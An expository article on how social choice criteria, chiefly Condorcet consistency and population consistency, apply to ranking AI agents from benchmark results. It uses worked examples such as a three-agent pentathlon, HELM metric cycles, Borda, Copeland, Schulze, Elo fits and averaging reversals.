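# Condorcet Consistency and Population Consistency in Ranking AI Agents

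## How test results become votes

Condorcet consistency and population consistency are criteria for rules that combine many rankings into one result. Both come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, where the rankings are voters' ballots and the rule is a voting method. AI researchers have borrowed the theory to decide which of several agents, such as language models or game-playing programs, is best after testing them on many tasks.

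Condorcet consistency, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, requires that if an agent beats each other agent on more tasks than it loses to that agent, it must come first. Population consistency requires that an agent that comes first on each of two separate sets of tasks also come first on the merged set. No rule that names winners meets both requirements in every case, so an evaluator who picks such a rule gives up at least one of them, knowingly or not. This conflict concerns ballots, but tests produce scores, so the evaluator must also choose how to turn scores into ballots.

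### Scores on unlike scales

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation problem as a set of tasks, a set of agents and a way of measuring how any agent does on any task. Its usual example is the Arcade Learning Environment, a suite of 57 classic Atari games, where the measure is an agent's average in-game score over thousands of plays. The evaluator wants to find the best agent or rank them all.

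The obvious move is to average the scores. But a point in one Atari game has no fixed worth in another, and the trouble gets worse when the measurements differ in kind. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a small case from HELM, a public suite of tests for language models. On questions of formal logic, HELM recorded these figures for three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
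|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy is better, and so are less time and less length. Adding up a row of this table requires first deciding how many seconds a 0.01 gain in accuracy is worth.

Publishers of leaderboards decide how much a lead on one test counts against a lead on another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists components that include pass rates, a hallucination rate subtracted from one and, for a test of office work, an Elo rating, which is a number fitted to the results of pairwise comparisons. To put the Elo rating on a scale like the others, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 200 Elo points thus becomes 0.10, and at that test's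 weight of 15% it adds 1.5 points to an index that runs to 100. To make up those points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test with a weight of 10%, a rival would need a pass rate 15 percentage points higher. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the rival would need 30. The firm keeps the range fixed so that the test's contribution stays stable over time, which is a sensible reason, but it does not make 2,000 the correct divisor for weighing office work against coding.

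### Tasks as voters

Economists met the same difficulty with people, since one person's utility of 7 and another's of 5 may not measure the same thing. *Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss, 2012) gives this as the reason abstract social choice theory works mainly with orderings. An ordering stays the same under any change of scale that keeps better results above worse ones. For example, the same model leads on office work whether Artificial Analysis divides scores by 1,000 or by 2,000.

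An evaluator can discard the scores and keep only the agents' ranking on each task. Each task is then a voter, its ranking is a ballot, and the agents are the candidates. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) treated tasks as voters and systems as candidates, and offered eight rules for counting the ballots. From 2023 on, Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind and several co-workers developed the idea for agents in general, under the name Voting-as-Evaluation. In their Atari example, sorting the agents by average score in one game produces one complete vote, so 57 games produce 57 votes.

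When agents play against each other, each game can also count as a voter. A game of Diplomacy, a board game for seven, ranks its players by how many supply centres they hold at the end, and a chess game ranks two players. Ballots of unequal length are harder to combine, because first place among two is easier to get than first place among seven, so it is simplest to assume that every task ranks every agent, without ties.

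The mapping discards all information about the size of the differences between scores. An agent that scores slightly higher than another on three tasks and much lower on two wins 3 to 2. Scores are also noisy, and a difference that a second run would reverse counts as much as a large one. How much this matters depends on how far the evaluator trusts the scales. If all the tasks report pass rates on questions of similar difficulty, the differences are informative and there is a fair case for keeping them. The case is much weaker when the tasks use different units, such as seconds, bytes and Elo points.

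### The pentathlon

A small example from the work on Voting-as-Evaluation is enough to show most of what follows. Three agents, A, B and C, compete in a pentathlon, and the five events order them like this:

| Event | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 5 | B | C | A |

Written in a line, the profile (the full list of orderings that a rule receives) is ABC, ACB, CAB, CAB, BCA.

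Now take the agents two at a time and ignore the third. A finishes ahead of B in events 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B ahead of A only in event 5, so A leads B by 4 to 1. Between A and C, A is ahead in events 1 and 2 and C in the other three, so C leads by 3 to 2. B is ahead of C in events 1 and 5, C is ahead of B in events 2, 3 and 4, and C leads again by 3 to 2. These six numbers make up the count matrix, in which each entry is the number of events where the agent of the row finished ahead of the agent of the column:

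| Count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The two entries for any pair add up to five, since every event puts one of the two ahead. Subtracting from each entry its mirror image across the diagonal gives the margin matrix:

| Margin | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| **B** | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| **C** | +1 | +1 | 0 |

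The entries below the diagonal repeat those above it with the signs reversed, so three margins contain all the information: A beats B by 3, C beats A by 1, and C beats B by 1. C has a positive margin over every other agent, which makes it a strong Condorcet winner, although both of its wins are as narrow as five events allow.

The margins don't show which events produced them. A reader can't tell from the matrix alone that C came last in event 1, or that most of its lead over both rivals came from the same two events, 3 and 4.

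### What a rule returns

Some rules return a set of winners, which has more than one member when agents tie. Others return a ranking of all the agents. A few give each agent a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one, which social choice theorists call a lottery. In the pentathlon, a rule that favours C would return the set {C}, the ranking CAB, or a probability of 1 on C. A rule that cannot separate A from C would return the set {A, C}, a ranking in which the two share the top, or perhaps a probability of one half for each. This lottery is more definite than the set because it fixes how often each agent should be chosen, while the set leaves the choice to the evaluator.

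A company that will install one model needs a winner, while a public leaderboard needs a ranking. A ranking is also useful when the first choice is unavailable, which Brandt and colleagues point out for elections and which is also true for models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published ratings led by Claude Fable 5, which nobody could use at the time, so a buyer had to turn to the second model, Claude Opus 4.8.

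Whether the two criteria conflict also depends on what a rule returns. They conflict for rules that return sets of winners. Kemeny's rule, which returns rankings, satisfies a version of both, and so do maximal lotteries, which return probabilities. This is because population consistency applies only when two sets of tasks give the same result, which happens less often when the result is a whole ranking than when it is just the top agent.

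### Equal treatment and its weights

Most of the rules in the debate share two further properties. *Anonymity* requires all tasks to count equally, so the result stays the same if two tasks exchange their orderings. An anonymous rule depends only on how many tasks gave each ordering, which for the pentathlon is one ABC, one ACB, two CAB and one BCA. *Neutrality* requires the same for agents. If two agents exchange names in every ordering, they exchange places in the result and nothing else changes. Using event 1 to break ties violates anonymity, while breaking them alphabetically or in favour of the older model violates neutrality.

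Together, anonymity and neutrality make some ties unavoidable, and the formal-logic table from HELM is an example. Its three metrics are the voters, and they rank the models GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by time; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by length. Renaming GPT-4 as Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 as GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 as GPT-4 produces the same three orderings, attached to different metrics. Anonymity then requires the result to stay the same, but neutrality requires it to change along with the names. The only set of winners that meets both requirements contains all three models, and the only lottery that does so gives each model a probability of one third. An evaluator who picks one winner from such a tie by tossing coins is already using probabilities.

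In this table, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one, so the majorities form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched triples of accuracy and efficiency metrics and found such cycles in 51 of HELM's 57 subjects. That figure doesn't show how often tasks produce cycles, because accuracy and efficiency metrics conflict in a way that two tests of ability need not.

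Neutrality between agents is hard to object to. Anonymity between tasks is more doubtful, because giving each task one vote is a choice of weights, even though it can look like a refusal to set them. Unlike people, tests have no claim to an equal vote, and many of them are nearly copies of each other. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) measured this overlap in benchmarks for agents, using the scores of 16 combinations of a model and the software around it. On the 164 tasks of HumanEvalFix, a coding benchmark, a single statistical component (one pattern of strong and weak results across the 16 systems) accounted for 86.2% of the variation, and two were enough for 90%. FinanceAgent has only 50 tasks but needed six components to reach 90%. An evaluator who pools the two benchmarks and gives each task one vote gives HumanEvalFix 164 of the 214 votes, more than three quarters, although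 by this measure it contains less variety than FinanceAgent.

The pentathlon also has a pair of twins, events 3 and 4, which both gave CAB. Suppose they test nearly the same thing, and the organiser drops event 4. A still leads B, now by 3 to 1, but C ties 2 to 2 with both A and B. C no longer beats anyone, so it comes first only if the organiser counts both events.

An evaluator can give components unequal weights and still preserve anonymity by entering repeated ballots. Every weight in the current Intelligence Index is a multiple of 5%, so an evaluator could keep the weights and drop the averaging by entering three copies of the ordering for a component at 15%, two at 10% and one at 5%, for a total of twenty ballots. The rule would treat all ballots alike, and the number of copies would reflect a judgement about each component's importance. Artificial Analysis, which makes the index, has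 revised such judgements. The version it described in June 2026 gave 20% to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that the current version omits.

What counts as one task is also open. The index includes a test of 3,000 factual questions and a coding test of 66 problems. If each test counts as one vote, the two have equal weight, but if each question does, the factual test has about 45 times as many votes as the coding test. Nearly every ballot would then also be full of ties, because a single question only separates the agents that got it right from those that did not.

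### The same record, a different result

Let the five events stand as they are, then, with one vote each, and count places instead of pairs:

| Agent | First places | Second places | Third places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A and C have identical records. Any scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives fixed points for each place and adds them up, must therefore give them the same total. The Borda rule, for instance, gives two points for a first place here, one for a second and none for a third, and A and C both finish on 6, with B on 3. Many benchmarks use the mean win rate instead, an agent's average share of wins against each rival. It comes to 0.6 for A, 0.6 for C and 0.3 for B. The agreement is no accident: when no task contains ties, mean win rate always ranks agents exactly as Borda does, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note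 in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*

Yet C beat A in three of the five events and beat B in three. Did C win the pentathlon, or only tie with A?

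## Condorcet consistency: the agent that beats every other

Condorcet consistency makes C the winner of the pentathlon: C beat both rivals, and the criterion takes nothing else into account.

δ(x, y) denotes the margin of agent x over agent y. Agent x is a strong Condorcet winner if δ(x, y) > 0 for every other agent y, and a weak one if δ(x, y) ≥ 0 for every other agent y. A profile can have several weak winners but at most one strong winner, because two strong winners would each have to beat the other. If the organiser of the pentathlon drops event 4, A and C tie with each other and lose to no one, so both are weak Condorcet winners and there is no strong one. With an odd number of tasks and no ties within a task, every margin is odd and therefore nonzero, so the two definitions are equivalent.

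### When no agent beats all the others

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner of either kind. The smallest example is a cycle of three tasks, ABC, BCA and CAB, in which every agent loses to another agent. HELM's metrics formed a cycle like this on formal logic.

Condorcet consistency places no requirement on a rule in such cases, and Condorcet rules differ in how they handle them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the pentathlon, compares four rules that return no probabilities: Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze, and Kemeny's rule, which chooses a whole ranking at once.

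Copeland's rule gives an agent one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each rival it ties with. In the pentathlon, C scores 2, A scores 1 and B scores 0, so the ranking is CAB.

Ranked pairs sorts the pairwise victories from largest margin to smallest, then accepts each in turn unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is the agent that no other agent beats in the accepted victories.

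Schulze's rule uses chains of victories. If A beats B and B beats C, those victories form a chain from A to C that is as strong as the narrower of the two. A ranks above C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than the strongest chain from C to A.

Suppose that of nine tasks, four give the ordering ABC, three give BCA and two give CAB. B beats C by 5, A beats B by 3, and C beats A by 1, forming a cycle. Under Copeland, each agent has one point, so all three tie. Ranked pairs accepts B over C, then A over B, and rejects C over A because it would complete the cycle, so A wins. Schulze compares the chain from A through B to C, which has strength 3, with C's direct win over A, which has strength 1. This places A above C, and a similar comparison places A above B, so A also wins under Schulze.

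Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) show in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that, with three agents, ranked pairs and Schulze always return the same winners, and that Copeland returns all three agents in every cycle. Condorcet proposed in 1785 keeping the two largest majorities when three form a cycle. With four or more agents, ranked pairs and Schulze can disagree.

Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze all choose a strong Condorcet winner when there is one. Among m agents, the winner has a Copeland score of m − 1, and every other agent scores at most m − 2 because it has lost to the winner. Ranked pairs accepts all the winner's victories, since an agent that never loses cannot be part of a cycle. Under Schulze, no chain of victories can end at the winner, since no agent beats it.

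### The only winner, or one of the winners

Lanctot and colleagues call a rule Condorcet consistent if it identifies Condorcet winners when they exist. They specify in a footnote that if the rule returns a set, the set must contain those winners. Brandt and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the set to contain only the strong Condorcet winner when there is one.

The conflict with population consistency depends on which reading is used. Consider a rule that always declares every agent a winner. It meets the loose reading, because the Condorcet winner is always among the winners. It also meets population consistency, because an agent chosen on each of two sets of tasks is also chosen on the merged set. It treats all tasks alike and all agents alike. The rule is useless, but it shows that the loose reading alone doesn't make the two criteria incompatible. Lanctot and colleagues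 report that the criteria are incompatible for every rule that doesn't use chance. That is correct on the strict reading, and also for rules that always name exactly one winner, where the two readings coincide.

The pentathlon is a less artificial example that shows the difference between the two readings. Every scoring rule gives A and C equal totals, so both win under Borda, which satisfies the loose reading but violates the strict one. Brandt and colleagues use this profile, with different letters, to show that no scoring rule always makes the Condorcet winner the sole winner. Their proof covers even rules that give more points for second place than for first.

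The loose reading still has some force against ordinary scoring rules. Brandt and colleagues give an example with eleven voters, here eleven tasks:

| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 6 to 5. But B has five first places, four second places and two third places, while A has four, four and three. B's total therefore exceeds A's by the difference between the points for first place and the points for third. B is the sole winner under any scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for last and never gives more for a lower place than for a higher one.

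From here on, Condorcet consistency means the strict reading.

### Why an evaluator might want it

Majority comparisons are appealing partly because they need no common scale. Methods that use the scores themselves can go badly wrong when the scales differ. Nash averaging, for example, rates agents against an imagined opponent that chooses the tasks on which they do worst. Lanctot and colleagues point out that on raw scores from 54 Atari games, this opponent would put all its weight on skiing, where scores run below −10,000, and the other 53 games would not affect the ratings. Rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 prevents this but brings back the problem of choosing a scale.

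Borda doesn't need a common scale either, so avoiding one is not a reason to prefer a Condorcet rule to Borda. The argument needs the further premise that how two agents rank against each other should depend only on how those two performed. Majority comparison satisfies this premise by construction, but Borda and mean win rate do not, as the pentathlon shows. If B, the weakest of the three, withdraws, C's mean win rate stays at 0.6 while A's falls from 0.6 to 0.4, because A's average included four wins over B. The majority result between A and C does not change.

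Gordienko and colleagues draw the same contrast for leaderboards in their 2026 analysis of benchmark rigging. Adding or removing other models never changes the majority verdict on a fixed pair, but it can change the pair's order by mean win rate. In *Beyond Arrow*, they found this in HELM's data, with accuracy, time and length as the voters. They ranked fifteen models on world history questions by average rank, which is equivalent to Borda. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen but faster than Claude-3-Opus, GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth, although neither had any new results. Such additions reversed the order of existing models in 44 of 57 subjects.

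HELM's designers first ranked models by mean win rate because their tests used different metrics, and averaging scores across different metrics is problematic. In 2025 they used mean scores for a newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, partly because mean win rate depended on which models were in the comparison. Majority comparison avoids both problems. But the designers also complained that small variations in scores had too much effect on mean win rate, and majority comparison has the same weakness, because a tiny difference can decide which agent is ahead on a task.

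Third agents don't affect the verdict on a pair, but they can affect the ranking that a Condorcet rule builds from those verdicts. In a table of voting rules, *Vote'n'Rank* marks every rule, including Copeland, as failing independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that third agents never affect the order of two others. In the nine-task cycle above, ranked pairs and Schulze put A over C. If B withdraws, C comes first, because it beats A by 5 to 4. But a strong Condorcet winner stays first if any other agent withdraws, and a newcomer can displace it only by beating or tying with it.

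The last premise is that a majority of tasks should decide the outcome. For elections, Brandt and colleagues motivate this by noting that if any other candidate takes office, a majority of voters prefer the Condorcet winner and could act together to install it. Tasks don't form coalitions, so this argument doesn't apply directly to ranking agents. A better argument treats the tasks as a fair sample of the work ahead. An agent's share of wins against a rival then estimates how often it will do better than that rival on a new task, and the Condorcet winner will probably do better more often than not against any rival the evaluator compares it with. This supports the criterion only if the evaluator wants the agent that does better more often.

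### Ahead on 51 tasks, far behind on 49

Suppose ten agents are scored by pass rate on 100 tasks. On 51 tasks, A scores 71%, B scores 70% and the other eight agents score less. On the remaining 49, B scores 80%, the other eight come next, and A is last with 30%. A beats every other agent by 51 tasks to 49, so it is the strong Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet rule must rank it alone in first place. Yet A's average pass rate is only about 51%, while B's is about 75%.

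The criterion can be criticized for ignoring how much an agent loses by, but so can every rule that uses only orderings. Without the eight other agents, Borda would also have chosen A, by 51 points to 49.

With all ten present, B wins under Borda. First place is worth nine points and last place none, so A gets 459 points and B gets 849. Unlike majority comparison, Borda scores reflect how many places A falls on its bad tasks, but that number depends on which other agents are included. If the eight others are near-identical versions of one model, B's lead comes mostly from their presence and disappears when they are removed. An evaluator who wants the verdict on A and B to depend only on those two agents must therefore give up this measure of how far A falls.

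A's record is also what a developer might produce by training an agent on just over half the tasks in a benchmark. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of a leaderboard. They assumed, generously to the developer, that training on a task gives the model a perfect score there and does no harm elsewhere. They repeated the calculation for each of 22 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and each of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The medians were:

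| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

For pairwise majority, where a weak Condorcet winner counts as top, the medians are also the largest values possible. A model that is first on 29 of 57 subjects cannot lose to any other model, however badly it does on the other 28. Under mean win rate those 28 subjects still count, which is why rigging takes so many more subjects. Majority was much harder to rig than averaging on MMLU and slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard.

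Defenders of the criterion can reply that the sizes of wins and losses often can't be compared across tasks, for example when some tasks measure seconds and others Elo points. This doesn't apply here, because all 100 tasks report pass rates. If the questions are of similar difficulty and importance, B is the better agent for almost any purpose, and the evaluator should average the scores.

Even where the sizes are not comparable, the reply is only a partial answer. A buyer may know, without comparing tasks, that an agent with a 30% pass rate is unusable on a certain kind of task. An ordering cannot record this, because the agent is placed last whether it narrowly missed ninth place or failed completely.

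A lead of 51 to 49 is also weak evidence that A is ahead at all. If coin tosses had decided every task, a split at least this uneven would occur about 92% of the time. If a second run reversed two of A's one-point wins, B would beat A by 51 to 49. The criterion does not distinguish this lead from one of 90 to 10.

A model's losses can also be concentrated in one kind of task, which matters in practice. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, studied votes from LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. No other model they compared beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when they pooled all the votes, but that model fell well short in some languages when they split the votes by prompt language.

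## Population consistency: agreement that survives merging

Population consistency requires that an agent that comes first on each of two non-overlapping sets of tasks also come first on the merged set. It therefore concerns merging separate results, whereas Khalaf and colleagues split a pooled one. Suppose a company tests its agents on coding in March and on office work in June, and agent A comes first both times. Under a rule that violates the criterion, agent B could come first when the company pools the two rounds, and the company could then truthfully advertise either agent as the winner.

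The word "population" comes from elections, where it means a set of voters. For an evaluator, it means a set of tasks, not the number of people who use an agent.

The criterion applies only when some agent wins both sets. Suppose one set of three tasks gives the rankings ABC, ABC and BAC, and another gives CBA, CBA and BCA. Under Borda, A wins the first set with 5 points to B's 4, C wins the second set by the same score, and B wins the merged set with 8 points to 5 for each of the others. B won neither set, but this doesn't violate the criterion because no agent won both.

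### Three forms and several names

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) traces the criterion to three independent sources from 1973 and 1974, the earliest being Smith's *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973). Authors have since given the same requirement several names and have also used a single name for different requirements. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) lists four names for the strongest form alone. In the table, f(P) is the set of winners on a profile P, and P + P′ is the profile that merges P with a separate profile P′. The last two forms apply only when f(P) and f(P′) share at least one agent.

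| Requirement | In symbols | Who calls it what |
|---|---|---|
| Common winners stay winners | f(P) ∩ f(P′) ⊆ f(P + P′) | Brandl and Brandt: population consistency; Brandt and colleagues: subset-reinforcement |
| Merged winners are only common winners | f(P + P′) ⊆ f(P) ∩ f(P′) | Lanctot and colleagues: population consistency; Brandt and colleagues: superset-reinforcement |
| Merged winners are exactly the common winners | f(P + P′) = f(P) ∩ f(P′) | Brandt and colleagues: reinforcement; Smith: separability; H. P. Young: consistency |

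From here on, population consistency means that common winners stay winners, and reinforcement means equality.

The three forms differ only for rules that allow ties. For example, a rule might name as a winner every agent that comes first on at least one task. This rule satisfies population consistency, since an agent with a first place in each set also has one in the merged set. But it violates reinforcement. If one set has a single task, on which A comes first, and the other has two tasks, with A first on one and B first on the other, the merged winners are A and B, although only A won both sets.

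The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose an evaluator uses Borda and breaks ties alphabetically, but only when there are more than ten tasks. If A and B tie for first on each of two sets of six tasks, A is the only winner on the merged set of twelve. A won on both sets, as Lanctot and colleagues' version requires, but B no longer wins even though it did no worse than A on either set.

### What the criterion says about weights

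Population consistency doesn't determine how much each task should count. An evaluator can weight tasks by repeating ballots, and the criterion then applies to the resulting ballots.

Population consistency makes some decisions about weights unnecessary. Brandl and Brandt note that under population consistency, a winner on one profile also wins on any number of copies of it, because each copy agrees with the others. Suppose A wins on the coding tasks and on the office tasks. A then also wins on the two sets combined, even if the evaluator counts all the coding tasks three times or all the office tasks ten times. The evaluator can therefore leave open how much coding matters relative to office work. The weights within each set still matter, because they may affect whether A wins that set.

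### Why adding points is safe

Scoring rules add up fixed points for each place. Lanctot and colleagues define them so that a lower place never earns more points than a higher one, and first place earns more than last. The simplest scoring rule is plurality, which gives one point for first place and none for any other.

In the pentathlon, plurality gives A, B and C totals of 2, 1 and 2, so A and C tie, as they do under Borda. The Borda totals show what happens in a merger:

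| Events | A | B | C | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | A, C |
| 1, 4 and 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | A, B, C |
| All five | 6 | 3 | 6 | A, C |

Each total in the last row is the sum of the totals above it. An agent with the highest total in both sets also has the highest total in the merged set, because no rival had more points in either. An agent that trails in even one set, as B does in events 2 and 3, finishes behind every common winner. The winners on the merged set are therefore exactly the common winners, so every scoring rule satisfies reinforcement.

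The argument depends only on the points being added together, so it also holds for total scores on a common scale, and for weighted totals if each task keeps its weight when the sets merge.

### Young's theorem

In 1975 the social choice theorist H. P. Young proved that an anonymous, neutral and continuous rule for choosing winners satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a scoring rule (as stated by Brandt and colleagues). The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible voters, which here are tasks, so the rule must handle sets of tasks of every size. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, accordingly call this kind of consistency "the essential property of scoring functions".

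*Continuity* means that a large enough body of evidence outweighs a small one. For any two profiles P and P′, if we merge n copies of P with one copy of P′, then for large enough n every winner must also be a winner on P. The tasks in P′ may break a tie between the winners on P, but they can't make any other agent a winner.

Plurality with ties broken by Borda violates continuity. Suppose P has two tasks, ABC and BCA. A and B have one first place each, and B wins the tie-break by 3 points to 2. Now take 1,000 copies of P and add a single task that gives ABC. A wins with 1,001 first places to B's 1,000, although B leads by 3,001 to 2,002 on Borda points. A wins however many copies of P the evaluator adds. Composite rules like this one, which use one set of points to break the ties left by another, still satisfy reinforcement, and Young's theorem admits them if continuity is dropped. An evaluator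 who doesn't care about continuity therefore gains some ways of breaking ties but no fundamentally different kind of rule.

Young had proved a similar theorem in 1974 for rules that rank all the agents, and Merlin sets out the proof. Here consistency applies to each pair: if A ranks above B on one set and above or level with B on the other, A must rank above B on the merged set. The proof has three steps:

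1. Anonymity and neutrality force ties in small symmetric profiles. In events 2 and 3 of the pentathlon, for example, A and C just exchange places. By combining such profiles, Young shows that any two agents with the same number of firsts, seconds and so on must tie. The order of two agents therefore depends only on the differences between their place counts.
2. If A is ahead on two profiles, consistency puts A ahead on every mixture of them. The differences that put A ahead therefore form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Those that put B ahead form its mirror image.
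3. A flat boundary separates the two regions. Its equation assigns a fixed number to each place, and these numbers are the points.

As Merlin notes, the theorem does not require the points to decrease from first place to last, so a further condition is needed to exclude rules that give more points to lower places. The theorem also allows the rule that gives every place the same number of points and so always declares a tie among all the agents.

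### Elo and the Borda order

Many leaderboards publish ratings instead of points. Elo ratings, which came from chess, predict that agent i beats agent j with probability 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)), where rᵢ and rⱼ are their ratings. This is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a single strength and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two agents' strengths.

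Applying the model to the pentathlon means counting each event as three contests, one for each pair of agents. A and C each win six of their ten contests, and B wins three. These win counts equal the Borda totals, because Borda gives an agent one point for each agent it beats in an event, which is two points for first place and one for second.

Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. At the best fit, each agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has met equally often, a stronger agent has more expected wins than a weaker one, because it is more likely to beat any third agent and is the favourite when the two meet. The ratings therefore rank the agents by their actual total wins, which is the Borda order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this equivalence for models that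 learn from people's choices between pairs of options.

In the pentathlon, the fit rates A and C equally, about 147 Elo points above B. It predicts that A and C each beat B 70% of the time and that A beats C 50% of the time. In fact, A beat B in 80% of events, C beat B in 60%, and C beat A in 60%. One number per agent can't reproduce all three results, so the fit loses the details of who beat whom. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes Bradley–Terry as the only statistical model of paired comparisons for which the number of wins is a sufficient statistic, so for a given schedule, the fit needs no other information from the results.

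If an evaluator updates Elo ratings after each game, the order of the games can affect the ratings. Lanctot and colleagues avoid this by giving all three agents the same starting rating and applying all the results together in each round of updates. A and C then receive equal changes in every round, so C only ties for first place even though it is the strong Condorcet winner. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) shows that Elo can even rank another agent above the Condorcet winner.

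### When the comparisons are uneven

The match with Borda depends on every pair meeting equally often, and the same 2025 paper notes that evaluation data are often missing or unevenly spread. Suppose A beats B in 6 of 10 contests, B beats C in 9 of 10, and A never meets C. B has 13 wins from 20 contests and A has 6 from 10, so B leads in both total wins and share of wins. But Bradley–Terry rates A about 70 Elo points above B, because B got most of its wins against C, a weak opponent. This adjustment for opponents is a good reason to use the model when the schedule is uneven.

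But with an uneven schedule, the model no longer satisfies population consistency. Suppose an evaluator compares A and B only with a third agent, C, in two batches:

| | A's wins against C | B's wins against C | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 54 of 90 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | A |
| Batch 2 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | A |
| Merged | 63 of 100 (63%) | 77 of 100 (77%) | B |

C is the only opponent, so the ratings follow the win rates against C. A has the better rate in each batch, but most of its contests were in the batch where C was harder to beat, so B comes first after merging. An evaluator who can choose the schedule can prevent this by having every pair meet equally often. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* suggests reporting the share of games each competitor would be expected to win on that schedule. This makes the ratings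 easier to read, but it doesn't prevent the reversal, because the estimates still come from the uneven data.

### A familiar average that fails

Complete data do not guarantee population consistency either. Evaluators often average scores within each category of tasks and then average the category means, so that a large category doesn't dominate a small one. Suppose a benchmark with two categories, X and Y, is split into two halves. Half 1 has nine tasks in X, where A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.8 on each, and one task in Y, where A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2. Half 2 has one task in X, where A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2, and nine tasks in Y, where A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.8 on each.

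| | A: mean in X | A: mean in Y | A: overall | B: mean in X | B: mean in Y | B: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | **0.55** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Half 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | **0.55** | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Merged | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.74 | **0.74** |

A leads by 0.55 to 0.50 in both halves, but B leads by 0.74 to 0.35 after merging because the tasks' weights change. In half 1, Y has only one task, so that task counts for half the result. In the merged set, Y has ten tasks, so the same task counts for a twentieth. B does better on nine of the ten tasks in each half, and a plain average over tasks would put B ahead by 0.74 to 0.35 in each half and overall.

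An evaluator can give categories equal weight and still avoid reversals. One way is to calculate each task's weight once, from the full benchmark, and keep it when reporting on a part, so that the weighted totals for the parts add up to the total for the whole. Another is to divide every category between the halves in the same proportion, which makes the merged average a weighted mean of the two half-averages. Neither method helps if the second half consists of tasks that nobody had planned when the first results came out.

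Ranking by median score can violate population consistency even without categories. If A scores 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on three tasks and B scores 0.4, 0.4 and 1, A has the higher median, 0.5 to 0.4. On three more tasks, A scores 0, 0.9 and 0.9 and B scores 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so A leads again, 0.9 to 0.8. Over all six tasks, A's median is 0.5 and B's is 0.8, so B leads.

### Which points, and which agents?

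Population consistency does not determine how many points each place should receive, and the choice can decide the winner. Suppose three tasks give the ranking ABC and two give BCA. A wins by 3 to 2 under plurality, but B wins by 7 to 6 under Borda. If first place is worth one point and last place nothing, B wins whenever second place is worth more than a third of a point. An evaluator who picks the scale after seeing the results can choose whether A or B wins and still truthfully claim that the rule satisfies population consistency.

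Other requirements can narrow the choice, and Merlin surveys results of this kind. Borda is the only scoring rule that never chooses an agent that loses to every other agent. Plurality is the only anonymous and neutral rule that satisfies reinforcement and gives the same result when the evaluator removes an agent that another agent beats on every task. Being unaffected by such removals would suit a leaderboard that regularly retires old versions once newer ones beat them on every task. The evaluator still has to decide which property matters more, but that decision is easier to defend in advance than a bare list of points.

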